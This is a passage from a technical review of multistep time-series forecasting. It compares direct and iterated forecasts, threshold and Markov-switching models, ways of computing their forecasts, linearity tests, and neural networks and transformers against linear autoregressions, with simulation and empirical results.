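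Iterating a nonlinear model can produce nonlinear terms that the model itself doesn't contain. Green and colleagues give the example of a one-step model that includes the product of the last two values. Applying it twice produces squares and higher-order terms, which a direct two-step model of the same form lacks. Iteration may therefore reduce the bias of a nonlinear model, although the usual rule is that it increases bias and reduces variance. Green and colleagues tested this with very small neural networks on ETTm1, a standard set of electricity transformer data. Two steps ahead, the iterated networks had smaller average errors than the direct ones, but their errors varied more between training runs.

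This makes the earlier comparisons of linear and nonlinear models on hundreds of series harder to interpret. As Kock and Teräsvirta point out, Stock and Watson used direct forecasts, while Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros used iterated ones. Smooth transition models did much better in the study with iterated forecasts. That study also tested for linearity first, so the models' better results may have come from the testing, the iteration or both.

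Recent neural forecasting models use both methods. According to Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, the original Chronos, a model pretrained on many series, forecasts recursively, while its faster successor, Chronos-Bolt, forecasts directly. *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) proposes forecasting a block of several steps directly, then feeding the whole block back into the model to forecast the next one.

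### Direct and iterated forecasts of 170 US series

The balance between robustness and estimation noise differs from series to series, so Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) measured it on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002 in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*. Their models were all linear, with 4 lags, 12 lags, or a number chosen by a statistical criterion. They re-estimated every model each month from the data available at the time and forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, in most cases starting in 1979.

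The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's MSFE to the iterated forecast's, so a ratio above 1 means the iterated forecast was more accurate on average.

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35 series) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135 series) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
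| | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

For series other than prices, such as output, employment and interest rates, iterated forecasts were on average at least as accurate as direct forecasts at every horizon, and their advantage grew with the horizon. Across all 170 series, an iterated forecast had the smallest MSFE for 70% at 3 months and 81% at 24 months. Marcellino and colleagues attribute this to the direct method's larger estimation error. In support, they note that direct forecasts did slightly better in the second half of the forecast period, when the models had more data.

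Prices, wages and money resemble the two-level series. With only four lags, the direct method reduced the MSFE by 13% on average at 12 months. But giving the iterated model 12 lags instead of 4 reduced it by 20%, and the direct method then gave no further reduction. Marcellino and colleagues also fitted models with a past-shock term to the eight price and wage series that gained most from direct forecasting. When they modelled monthly growth rates, the weights on the past shock ranged from 0.50 to 0.94, compared with 0.627 in the two-level example. When this weight is large, the best linear forecast depends on more past values than a short autoregression includes.

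The study makes iteration an unlikely explanation for poor long-horizon forecasts of most US economic series. If iterating had badly distorted the linear forecasts, fitting a separate linear model for each horizon should have produced large gains. The only large average gains were for prices, wages and money, when the models had too few lags. Estimation noise could have hidden a small gain elsewhere, but probably not a large one. The study included no nonlinear models, so it cannot show whether one would have done better.

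### A simulated sunspot cycle

The opposite case is a strongly nonlinear series forecast by a linear model with many lags. Kock and Teräsvirta used a small neural network, previously fitted to the annual sunspot numbers, to simulate 100 series of 600 values each, with a fairly regular cycle of about 11 years. They forecast each series with an AR(10) and with neural networks whose nonlinear terms were chosen by two automatic procedures, QuickNet and Autometrics. The procedures chose from a list of 1,002 terms that included the two true ones, which gave the networks an advantage they would not have on real data.

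The table shows each model's RMSFE divided by the true model's. The last column shows the effect of a filter that replaces implausible forecasts.

| Model | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 5 years, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(10), iterated | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.98 |
| AR(10), direct | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.31 | 2.16 |
| QuickNet, iterated | 1.17 | 1.24 | 180.8 | 1.52 |
| QuickNet, direct | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.93 |
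| Autometrics, iterated | 1.02 | 0.97 | 3.51 | 1.45 |
| Autometrics, direct | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.90 |

The iterated AR(10)'s RMSFE is 33% larger than the true model's at one year and 35% larger at five, so the relative gap barely grows. The absolute gap grows from 0.60 to 1.45, but the true model's error grows almost as fast. Differences of a few percentage points don't mean much in a simulation this small. For example, one network's error in the simulation is 3% smaller than the true model's at two years, which should not happen on average.

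Direct fitting hardly changes the AR(10)'s results. Kock and Teräsvirta explain that ten lags cover almost a whole cycle, so values from the previous cycle make up for the recent ones that a direct forecast lacks. They add that the results for an AR(1) would have been quite different. With ten lags and 600 observations, neither short memory nor iteration seems to be much of a problem, and most of the 33% loss, which is already present at the first step, probably comes from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear series.

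### Exploding forecasts and the filter

QuickNet's ratio of 181 at five years comes from the few iterated forecasts that exploded. The S-shaped functions in each network level off at large values, so once a forecast strays far enough, only the network's linear part still changes with it. If that part's weights are explosive, each iteration takes the forecast further away. Kock and Teräsvirta note that an estimated network can be explosive even when the series itself looks stationary.

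A single exploding forecast can dominate the average. The true model's typical error is 4, so if each of the 100 series supplied one five-year forecast, one error of about 7,400 would be enough to produce the ratio of 181. Direct forecasting avoids this problem because it applies each model only once. At five years, the direct networks' RMSFEs were only 12% and 13% above the true model's.

Kock and Teräsvirta's filter replaces a forecast with the latest value if the forecast change over $h$ years is larger than any $h$-year rise or fall in the last 120 observations. The filter removes the explosive forecasts, but it makes all the direct forecasts and the iterated AR(10) much worse.

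The filter makes forecasts worse because "no change" is a very poor five-year forecast for a series with an 11-year cycle. Five years after a peak, the series is close to a trough. A no-change forecast five years ahead for a perfectly regular 11-year wave has an MSFE 3.9 times the variance of the series, while a forecast of the mean has an MSFE equal to the variance. The filter also acts when a model forecasts an unusually large swing, which is often when a large swing is coming. Even so, the harm to the AR(10) is surprisingly large, since a linear model should rarely forecast a bigger swing than any in the past 120 years.

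Stock and Watson's filter, which falls back on the sample mean, would do less harm to forecasts of a cyclical series. But when a series wanders far from its mean for long periods, the latest value is a better substitute than the mean. Kock and Teräsvirta leave open how to design a useful filter for cyclical series.

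## Forecasting several steps ahead with threshold and regime-switching models

Threshold and Markov-switching models could forecast better than linear models because they allow for changes of regime. To forecast several steps ahead with them, however, the forecaster has to average over possible future regimes, estimate where one regime ends and the next begins, and judge which regime the series is in now. Mistakes in any of these tasks can add more forecast error than the linear model's misfit does.

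### The average of a function is not the function of the average

Clements and Smith (1997), in *The Performance of Alternative Forecasting Methods for SETAR Models*, simulated a range of two-regime threshold models to compare ways of computing their forecasts. One of the models is

$$y_{t+1} = \begin{cases} -0.8\,y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} & \text{if } y_t \le 0 \\ 0.6\,y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} & \text{if } y_t > 0 \end{cases}$$

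where the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose that the latest value is 0.5. The forecast for the next step is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and feeding this back into the model gives $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$ for the step after.

That second forecast is too low. Suppose for simplicity that the shock is either 0.5 or −0.5, with equal probability. The next value is then 0.8 or −0.2. From 0.8 the model forecasts 0.48, and from −0.2 it forecasts 0.16, because the slope below zero is negative. These forecasts average 0.32. With normal shocks, the exact two-step conditional mean is 0.298.

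If the slope were 0.6 everywhere, the two branches would give 0.48 and −0.12, which average 0.18, the same as the iterated forecast. Iterating is therefore correct for a linear model. In the threshold model, the slope increases at zero, and a forecaster who ignores the shocks leaves out the chance that the series lands on the other side of zero.

The error persists at long horizons. The iterated forecast shrinks to zero, but the series averages about 0.33 because the rule turns negative values into positive ones. Estima's *TAR Models*, a chapter on threshold models from a statistical software company, gives a real-data example using the gap between long-term and short-term US interest rates. In the fitted model, both regimes pull the gap towards −0.27 percentage points, so a forecast without shocks settles there. The correct forecast settles at about 0.85, because the pull is more than four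 times as strong below −0.27 as above it, so the gap spends most of its time above that level. In a linear model, by contrast, the size of the shocks does not affect the mean.

### Ways to compute the forecast

The simplest method is to iterate the skeleton, which is the model with its shocks set to zero. The forecast of 0.18 was made this way. The method gives the exact conditional mean one step ahead but is biased at longer horizons.

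Numerical integration gives the exact answer. If $f$ is the probability density of the shock and the model has one lag, the conditional mean $h$ steps ahead follows from the one for $h-1$ steps:

$$m_h(x) = \int m_{h-1}(z)\, f\big(z - m_1(x)\big)\, dz$$

Pemberton (1987) proposed computing $m_1$, then $m_2$ on a grid of values, then $m_3$, and so on. Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, point out that this approach requires knowing the distribution of the shocks and takes a lot of computing at long horizons. Extra lags add to the computing. With 50 grid points per lag, a model with three lags needs 125,000 points at every step.

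The Monte Carlo method replaces the integral with simulation:

1. Start from the latest observed values and compute the model's forecast for the next step.
2. Draw a random shock from a normal distribution with the variance of the current regime, and add it to the forecast.
3. Treat the result as the new latest value, check which side of the threshold it puts the series on, and repeat until step $h$.
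4. Repeat the whole path many times with fresh shocks.
5. Average the values that the paths reach at step $h$.

Clements and Smith averaged 500 simulated paths for each forecast. The random error in that average adds only 0.2% of the noise variance to the MSFE. The same program works for any number of lags or regimes.

The bootstrap differs only in step 2, where it draws the shocks from the model's past errors in the same regime instead of assuming they are normally distributed. This helps when the shocks are skewed or have a few extreme values.

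Al-Qassam and Lane proposed a faster approximation, which De Gooijer and De Bruin adapted to threshold models. It treats every future value as normally distributed. If $p$ is the resulting probability that the series will be below the threshold $r$ at step $k-1$, the forecast for step $k$ is

$$\hat y_k = p\,(a_1 + b_1\hat y_{k-1}) + (1-p)(a_2 + b_2\hat y_{k-1}) + (b_2-b_1)\,\hat\sigma_{k-1}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{r-\hat y_{k-1}}{\hat\sigma_{k-1}}\right)$$

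where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\hat\sigma_{k-1}$ is the standard deviation of the forecast error at step $k-1$. In the example, $p$ is 0.27. The first two terms add up to 0.065 and the last one is 0.233, which gives 0.298 again. The last term is needed because the values that fall below the threshold are on average lower than $\hat y_{k-1}$, and those above it are higher. At two steps the formula is exact if the shocks are normal. Later it is approximate, since a value that has passed through a bent rule is no longer normal.

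Finally, the forecaster can fit a separate threshold model that predicts the value $h$ steps ahead directly. This avoids simulation, but a model with two straight lines cannot match the true two-step conditional mean, which is curved on both sides of the threshold. Politis and Wu add that a direct model ignores the observations between the current value and the one being forecast, and that its errors depend on one another even when the original shocks are independent.

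### How the methods compare

In each of 1,000 replications, Clements and Smith generated 210 values, estimated the models on the first 200 and forecast the last ten. They treated the delay and the number of lags as known and estimated the threshold and the coefficients. The table shows the ratio of each method's MSFE to that of the Monte Carlo method, for models with normal shocks and no constants.

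| Slopes below and above zero | Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 and 0.6 | Linear AR(1) | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| | Skeleton | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| | Direct threshold model | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 and −0.8 | Linear AR(1) | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| | Skeleton | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| | Direct threshold model | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Linear AR(1) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
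| | Skeleton | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| | Direct threshold model | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

With slopes of −0.8 and 0.6, the skeleton forecast is more accurate than the linear model's at the first step but less accurate from the second step on. By the fifth step, its MSFE is 19% larger than the linear model's, even though it comes from a model of the correct form. The linear model avoids this problem because its constant gives it roughly the right long-run mean. Iterating threshold models without shocks could therefore make nonlinear models appear to fail at long horizons when only the forecasting method is at fault.

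The bootstrap and the normal approximation were within about 1% of the Monte Carlo method in these designs. When the shocks were strongly skewed, the bootstrap did better, though rarely by much more than 2%. The normal approximation sometimes failed with non-normal shocks because its formula for the forecast variance produced exploding values at long horizons.

The difference between the linear model's losses of 9% and 18% in the first two designs in the table is due to chance in the simulation. Reversing the sign of every value turns the first design into the second, and normal shocks are symmetric, so the linear model's true loss must be the same in both. Clements and Smith instead suggest that the linear model loses more when the positive slope is below the threshold.

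Adding constants greatly changes the linear model's relative accuracy. With slopes of −0.8 and 0.6 and constants of 0.5 and −0.5, the series tends to jump back and forth across the threshold. The linear model's MSFE is then 87% larger at one step and 13% larger at two, but no larger at five. If both constants are 0.5, the series stays almost entirely in the upper regime, and the linear model does 5% better at one step.

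In one design, with slopes of −0.8 and −0.6 and constants of 0.5 and −0.5, the linear model's loss grows with the horizon, from 14% at one step to 23% at two and 37% at five. Without shocks, this series alternates between 1.73 and −1.54 forever, but the alternation in an AR(1) forecast fades. In nearly all the other designs, the advantage of a correctly computed threshold forecast is gone by the fifth step.

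### Carrying regime probabilities forward

Markov-switching models are easier to forecast with, because the regime changes independently of the series. The forecaster needs only the probability of each regime now and a table of the probabilities of moving between them, the transition matrix. For an expansion that continues with probability 0.9 and a recession that continues with probability 0.75, the matrix and its square are

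$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.10 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.835 & 0.165 \\ 0.4125 & 0.5875 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row of $P^2$ gives a probability of 0.59 that an economy now in recession will be in recession two quarters from now. The matrix $P^h$ gives the corresponding probabilities for $h$ quarters ahead. The probability of recession falls to 0.41 after four quarters and settles at 0.29, the long-run share of quarters spent in recession.

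Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, shows that with two regimes, the gap between a regime's forecast probability and its long-run share is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step. Here $\lambda$, the measure of regime persistence used earlier (the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same regime, minus 1), is 0.65. If $\lambda$ were zero, knowing today's regime would not help predict tomorrow's.

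How much the regime adds to the forecast also depends on what switches. In the model of US output discussed earlier, the mean growth rate switches, and the regimes add almost nothing because $\lambda$ is nearly equal to the autoregressive slope. Krolzig also considers a model in which the constant of the autoregression switches, so that growth approaches its new average gradually. If the constants are $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ and the slope is $\alpha$, forecasts that start from the same latest value in the two regimes differ by

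$$(\nu_1-\nu_2)\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha^{h-i}\lambda^i$$

With $\alpha = 0.64$, $\lambda = 0.65$ and constants one percentage point apart, the difference is 0.65 points at one quarter, 0.84 at two, 0.81 at three and 0.70 at four. In the version with a switching mean, the same slope and persistence give a difference of about 0.01 points. The regime matters more when the constant switches because the constant raises or lowers growth in every quarter the regime lasts, and the autoregression carries each of those effects into later quarters.

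Krolzig tested Hamilton's model of US output growth on data from 1985 to 1996, after Hamilton's sample ended, with forecasts up to eight quarters ahead. A linear autoregression forecast slightly better overall. On data simulated from Hamilton's model, that model forecast best at short horizons, but by a small margin. A model with three regimes forecast the path of output around the 1990–91 recession much better than a linear one, though this is evidence from a single recession.

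### What a misjudged regime costs

In *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (1999), Dacco and Satchell study exchange rates that drift upward in one regime and downward in the other. They prove that even a forecaster who knows the true model can do worse than a random walk, because a small error rate in forecasting the regime is enough to remove the model's advantage.

Suppose, as a simple case, that the averages of the two regimes are $D$ apart and that the forecaster picks a regime and forecasts its average. If the choice is wrong with probability $q$, the mistakes add $qD^2$ to the MSFE. Always forecasting the overall average adds $\pi(1-\pi)D^2$, where $\pi$ is the share of time in one of the regimes. Picking a regime therefore helps only if $q$ is below $\pi(1-\pi)$. This threshold is 25% if the regimes are equally common and 9% if one of them occurs a tenth of the time.

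The next table applies this to the expansions and recessions above. The two regimes' averages differ by one standard deviation of the shock, the shock variance is 1, and the forecaster knows the current regime for certain.

| Quarters ahead | Overall average | Current regime assumed to continue | Regimes weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.204 | 1.143 | 1.118 |
| 2 | 1.204 | 1.236 | 1.168 |
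| 4 | 1.204 | 1.335 | 1.198 |

Two quarters ahead, a forecast that assumes the current regime will continue is already worse than one that ignores regimes. It makes the same mistake as iterating a skeleton, which is to replace a range of possible futures with one of them. A forecast that weights the regimes by their probabilities is never worse than the overall average, provided the probabilities are right.

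Misidentifying the current regime increases forecast error most at short horizons. A forecaster who is certain of the wrong regime adds $\lambda^{2h}D^2$ to the weighted forecast's MSFE. This increase is 42% of the shock variance here at one quarter, 18% at two and 3% at four.

Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, used simulated series of 200 values to separate the forecast errors due to random shocks, future changes of regime, uncertainty about the current regime, and estimated coefficients. Beyond the first step, future changes of regime accounted for 40% to 65% of the total error and estimation for 10% to 15%. Uncertainty about the current regime contributed almost nothing, but their regimes were easy to distinguish because they were about three or more standard deviations apart. This uncertainty would matter more with regimes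 as close as those in the table.

Even though a Markov-switching model generated all the data, it lowered the RMSFE by only 2% to 7% at one step and by at most 2% at four steps, compared with a linear autoregression. Better estimation would add little, because the model's switches are random. A forecaster can predict them better only with information from outside the series, such as the term spread.

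### Uncertain regimes and the middle one

Uncertainty about past regimes can also distort the estimates. The usual estimate of a regime's average weights every past observation by the probability that it belongs to that regime. Suppose that the true averages are 0 and 1, and that an outside source, such as a survey, gives half of the observations a 0.8 probability of belonging to the high regime and the other half a 0.2 probability. If these probabilities are accurate, the weighted averages are 0.32 and 0.68. When the probability of the high regime is 0.8, the forecast is then 0.61, whereas the true averages would give 0.8.

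Boot and Pick (2016), in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, derive weights that correct for this dilution and conclude that the gain remains in large samples. Their derivation treats the regime probabilities as given. A forecaster who infers them from the series will assign an observation to the high regime partly because its value is high, which offsets the dilution. If the model is correct, the standard forecast should therefore approach the conditional mean as the sample grows, and no other weights can improve on that.

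The new weights may still help in series of ordinary length. In Boot and Pick's simulations with 200 observations, they lowered the one-step MSFE by up to 15% when the regimes were far apart but many observations were hard to classify. They gave no improvement when the regimes were one standard deviation apart. Cavicchioli (2024), in *Forecasting Markov switching vector autoregressions*, extends the weights to models of several series at once and also finds them more accurate than the standard forecast.

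Boot and Pick then forecast US GNP growth one quarter ahead from 1983 to 2014, using a three-regime model. The table shows the MSFE of the Markov-switching forecasts divided by that of the best linear model.

| Period | Average probability of the middle regime | Standard weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1993 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 1993–2003 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 2003–2014 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
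| Whole period | – | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The middle regime may explain why the improvement over the linear model was significant only in the first decade. If three regimes have average growth rates of −1, 0 and 1 and the outer two are equally common, the overall average is 0, the same as the middle regime's. A linear model then forecasts as well as possible whenever the series is in the middle regime. *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015), a summary of this research on Pick's website, attributes much of switching models' poor record to the choice of test period, since most comparisons use the calm decades after the mid-1980s. This fits the view that the gains depend on the regime, but it also means there may be no gains for long periods.

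### Estimating the threshold

The threshold in a threshold model is also unknown. Moving it changes the fit only when an observation switches sides, so the forecaster needs to try only values that occur in the data. Clements and Smith restrict the search to values between the 15th and 85th percentiles, which leaves enough observations on each side. With 200 observations and four possible delays, this comes to about 560 pairs of regressions. Rounded data can spoil the search. Estima notes that the published US unemployment rate has one decimal place, so nearly all of its monthly changes take one of five values.

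Estimates of a threshold model can change sharply when a little data is added. When Clements and Smith fitted one to US GNP growth up to the end of 1979, they estimated a delay of three quarters and, for contractions, the equation $0.970 + 0.298\,y_{t-1}$. With one more year of data, the delay became two quarters and the equation became $-0.456 + 0.410\,y_{t-1} - 0.918\,y_{t-2}$. If output has fallen by 0.5% in each of the last three quarters, the first model forecasts growth of 0.8% and the second a further fall of 0.2%.

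This instability changed the outcome of a well-known comparison. Tiao and Tsay had chosen the threshold, the delay and the number of lags from the whole record, including the period they were forecasting. Clements and Smith repeated the comparison for 1973 to 1990 and found that the threshold model's MSFE was nearly 10% lower than an AR(2)'s four quarters ahead. When they made these choices using only the data available at the time, the threshold model was worse than the AR(2) at horizons up to three quarters, and about 7% worse at three quarters.

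On these data, the skeleton seemed to be the best way to forecast with the threshold model at longer horizons. In forecasts for 1991 to 1994, its MSFE was also 8% to 14% lower than the Monte Carlo method's from two to five quarters ahead, although this comparison uses only twelve sets of forecasts. Averaging over simulated futures is the best method if the model is right, but if the estimated regimes are wrong, the simulated paths will still enter them and the average will include the resulting errors.

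### Testing for nonlinearity before forecasting

A forecaster can avoid this trouble by first testing whether the two regimes differ, but an ordinary test is invalid because searching for a threshold will produce some difference even in linear data. Three common methods address this problem.

Tsay's test sorts the observations by the value that would determine the regime, from lowest to highest, and fits a linear autoregression to the first few. It then adds the rest one at a time, forecasting each before adding it. If the series is linear, these forecast errors are unrelated to the past values in the regression. If the coefficients change at a threshold, the errors become systematic once the sorted data cross it, so the test can detect the change without locating the threshold.

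Hansen's approach corrects for the search over thresholds. The forecaster records the largest test statistic over all thresholds, repeats the search on many artificial data sets with no threshold, and counts how often they produce a statistic as large. For monthly changes in US unemployment from 1960 to 2013, Estima reports a p-value of 0.010 from Tsay's test and 0.002 from this bootstrap. For US GNP growth between 1947 and 1990, Clements and Smith note that Hansen could not reject a linear model.

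Teräsvirta's test is for smooth transition models. It replaces the transition function with a polynomial, which turns the model into an ordinary regression. With one lag, this is

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y_{t-1} + \beta_2 y_{t-1}^2 + \beta_3 y_{t-1}^3 + \beta_4 y_{t-1}^4 + e_t$$

and the series is linear if $\beta_2$, $\beta_3$ and $\beta_4$ are all zero. The threshold and the speed of transition no longer appear, so the usual tables apply.

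Whether a test rejects linearity can depend on how many lags the linear model has. Gobbi and Mulinacci (2020), in *State-Dependent Autoregressive Models*, ran four linearity tests on 778 weeks of volatility in the French, German and British stock markets. With one lag, every test rejected linearity in every market, with p-values below 0.004. With three lags, one of the four tests rejected it at the 5% level for France, one for Germany and three for Britain. Some of what looks like nonlinearity with one lag may therefore be longer memory, which a linear model can capture with more lags.

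Even a correct rejection of linearity applies only to the next step. With enough data, a test would rightly reject linearity in the threshold model with slopes of −0.8 and 0.6, yet the linear model's loss is 2% at two steps and zero at five. *Pretesting for multi-step-ahead exchange rate forecasts with STAR models* (Enders and Pascalau, 2015) sets out the pretest mentioned earlier, which extends Teräsvirta's test to these later steps and can spare the forecaster an unnecessary simulation.

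### Prediction intervals

The simulated paths also give a prediction interval without further simulation. If 95% of the paths end between two values, those values form a 95% interval. Wu and Politis show that this interval has the right coverage when the record is very long. With a shorter record it tends to be too narrow, because it accounts for future shocks but not for error in the estimated coefficients.

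Wu and Politis call their remedy a pertinent interval. The forecaster simulates a series as long as the real one from the fitted model, then re-estimates the model on the simulated series. The re-estimated model is used to forecast from the latest real values, and the original fitted model is used to simulate future values from the same starting point. The difference between the two is an artificial forecast error that includes the effect of estimation. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of errors to place around the real forecast. Wu and Politis also recommend drawing the shocks from the model's errors on observations left out of the fit, since errors on the data used for fitting are usually too small.

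Politis and Wu extend the method to series without assuming a form for the rule that generates them. They estimate the conditional mean at each point by averaging the values that followed similar past values. This averaging flattens peaks and troughs in the rule. Intervals for forecasts several steps ahead account properly for estimation error only if the forecaster corrects this bias.

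## Neural networks and pretrained forecasting models as alternatives

A threshold model forecasts well only if the forecaster has chosen roughly the right kind of nonlinearity. Neural networks and other machine-learning models avoid that choice by learning the shape of the conditional mean from the data, but they need either a long record or strict limits on how closely they fit the record. A forecaster with a short record can instead use a pretrained model, a network that a developer has already trained on a large collection of other series, and apply it to the new series without fitting anything.

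### How a neural network represents the conditional mean

The simplest network for a time series adds one bend to an AR(1). Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, write it as

$$y_t = \alpha_0 + \rho\,y_{t-1} + \lambda\tanh\big(\gamma(y_{t-1}-c)\big) + e_t$$

The tanh function rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. The coefficient $c$ sets where the bend lies, $\gamma$ sets how sharp it is, and $\lambda$ sets how much it adds to the forecast. Each additional unit adds another bend, and with enough units a network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range.

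For the series with two hidden levels, the best one-step forecast from the latest value is $0.9\tanh(y_t)$, which is a network with one unit and no linear part. After a value of 3, the network forecasts 0.90, while the least-squares line forecasts 1.35.

Finding the bends in data is harder. Thielbar and Dickey simulated this small network using 9,600 combinations of coefficients and starting values, with ten series of 1,000 values for each. The fitting procedure often failed to converge, even when it started from the true coefficients. The data also often showed little nonlinearity. When $\lambda$ and $\rho$ were both positive, an AR(1) fitted the simulated data almost as well as the true network one step ahead. One reason is that such a series can stay on one side of the bend, where tanh is flat and only the linear part varies.

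Larger networks need many more coefficients. With 12 lags, each unit adds 14 coefficients (a slope for every lag, a location and a weight), so five units add 70. By the earlier approximation $k\sigma^2/T$, estimating them freely from 40 years of monthly data would add about 15% to the one-step MSFE. Forecasters therefore penalize large coefficients or average many models. Forecasts from iterated networks can also explode, and most machine-learning studies forecast each horizon directly.

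### US macroeconomic series

*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) forecasts five monthly US series from 1980 to 2017, with 456 forecasts at each horizon. It relies mainly on two nonlinear methods, random forests and kernel ridge regression. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree uses a series of thresholds to divide past observations into groups, then forecasts the average outcome of the group that the current observation falls into. Kernel ridge regression forecasts from a weighted sum over all past periods, giving more influence to a period if its recent values resemble the current ones. A penalty keeps the weights small.

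All the forecasts were direct, and each model was fitted only to data from before the forecast date. The benchmark was a linear autoregression whose number of lags minimized the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Choosing the lags in other ways changed its RMSFE by no more than about 3% for industrial production and unemployment, so having too few lags is unlikely to explain the results for those series.

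The table shows each model's RMSFE divided by the benchmark's. The "many series" models also use a few factors that summarize 134 economic and financial series.

| Series | Model | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Kernel, own past only | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| | Linear, many series | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
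| | Kernel, many series | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Industrial production | Kernel, own past only | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | Linear, many series | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | Kernel, many series | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Term spread | Kernel, own past only | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Unemployment forecasts provide some of the best support for the view that linear models fail at long horizons, although the linear model is already behind at one month. With only past unemployment as input, the kernel method's lead over the linear autoregression grows from 6% at one month to 15% at two years, and it is significant at every horizon. Iteration cannot explain this growth, because both methods forecast each horizon directly. The target is the average monthly change over the horizon, so a lead confined to the first few months would normally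 shrink as the horizon grew.

The other series do not show the same pattern. For industrial production, the lead is 4% to 9%, with no clear trend. For the term spread, the result depends on how the forecaster tunes the kernel method. The version in the table has no real lead at any horizon, while a version tuned on the most recent quarter of the data was 22% worse than the benchmark at one month and 11% better at twelve. The choice of learner also matters. A random forest that used only past unemployment forecast about as accurately as the linear autoregression from three months to two years ahead.

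The average gain from nonlinearity across all five series rose with the horizon. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues contrast this with Stock and Watson's poor results for individual nonlinear models, and credit the improvement to combining flexible methods with careful protection against overfitting. They repeated the exercise with neural networks and boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) and reached similar conclusions. The gain was smaller on Canadian data.

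The nonlinear methods helped most when economic uncertainty was high, credit was tight or house prices were falling. Part of this may come from how the study measures gains. It divides each squared error by the variance of the series over the whole period, and errors are larger in turbulent times, so even a constant percentage improvement would look bigger then. *Predictive economics* (2025), a review of machine learning in economics, describes the gains as largest at long horizons and near turning points. But Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that nonlinearity contributed more in expansions than in recessions. In recessions, much of the improvement came from the additional series. Twelve months ahead, the linear model with many series cut the RMSFE for unemployment by 22% in recessions, while the kernel method using only past unemployment cut it by 20%.

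These forecasts also used revised figures, which a forecaster would not have had at the time. Kotchoni and Stevanovic's nonlinear model of GDP no longer had an advantage when they evaluated it against first published figures. Revisions matter less for unemployment than for output, however.

### Linear models against transformers

Machine-learning researchers usually test long-horizon forecasts on different data, such as hourly electricity use, road traffic and weather. From about 2019 they increasingly used transformers, neural networks in which the weight on each past value depends on the values themselves instead of being fixed.

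Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared five transformers with a simple linear model in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*. The model forecasts each future step directly as a fixed weighted sum of the last 336 values, so it is a linear autoregression with a long memory. They also tested a version that subtracts the latest value from the inputs and adds it back to the forecast. This version is still linear, but it adjusts at once when the level of the series shifts, as an autoregression fitted to changes does.

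The table compares both versions with FEDformer, the best of the five transformers overall, and with a no-change forecast. The figures are mean squared errors averaged over all steps up to the stated horizon, with each series rescaled to a variance of about 1.

| Series | Forecast | 96 steps | 192 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, hourly | Linear | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.169 | 0.203 |
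| | Linear, latest value subtracted | 0.141 | 0.154 | 0.171 | 0.210 |
| | FEDformer | 0.193 | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.246 |
| | No change | 1.588 | 1.595 | 1.617 | 1.647 |
| Power transformer readings (ETTh2), hourly | Linear | 0.288 | 0.377 | 0.452 | 0.698 |
| | Linear, latest value subtracted | 0.277 | 0.344 | 0.357 | 0.394 |
| | FEDformer | 0.346 | 0.429 | 0.496 | 0.463 |
| | No change | 0.432 | 0.534 | 0.591 | 0.588 |
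| Exchange rates, daily | Linear | 0.082 | 0.167 | 0.328 | 0.964 |
| | Linear, latest value subtracted | 0.089 | 0.180 | 0.331 | 1.033 |
| | FEDformer | 0.148 | 0.271 | 0.460 | 1.195 |
| | No change | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.305 | 0.823 |

On the power transformer readings, the plain linear model's error is 17% smaller than FEDformer's over 96 steps but 51% larger over 720. Subtracting the latest value makes the linear model's error over 720 steps 15% smaller than FEDformer's. The plain model's large error at 720 steps therefore came from how it handled the level of the series, which a linear model could correct.

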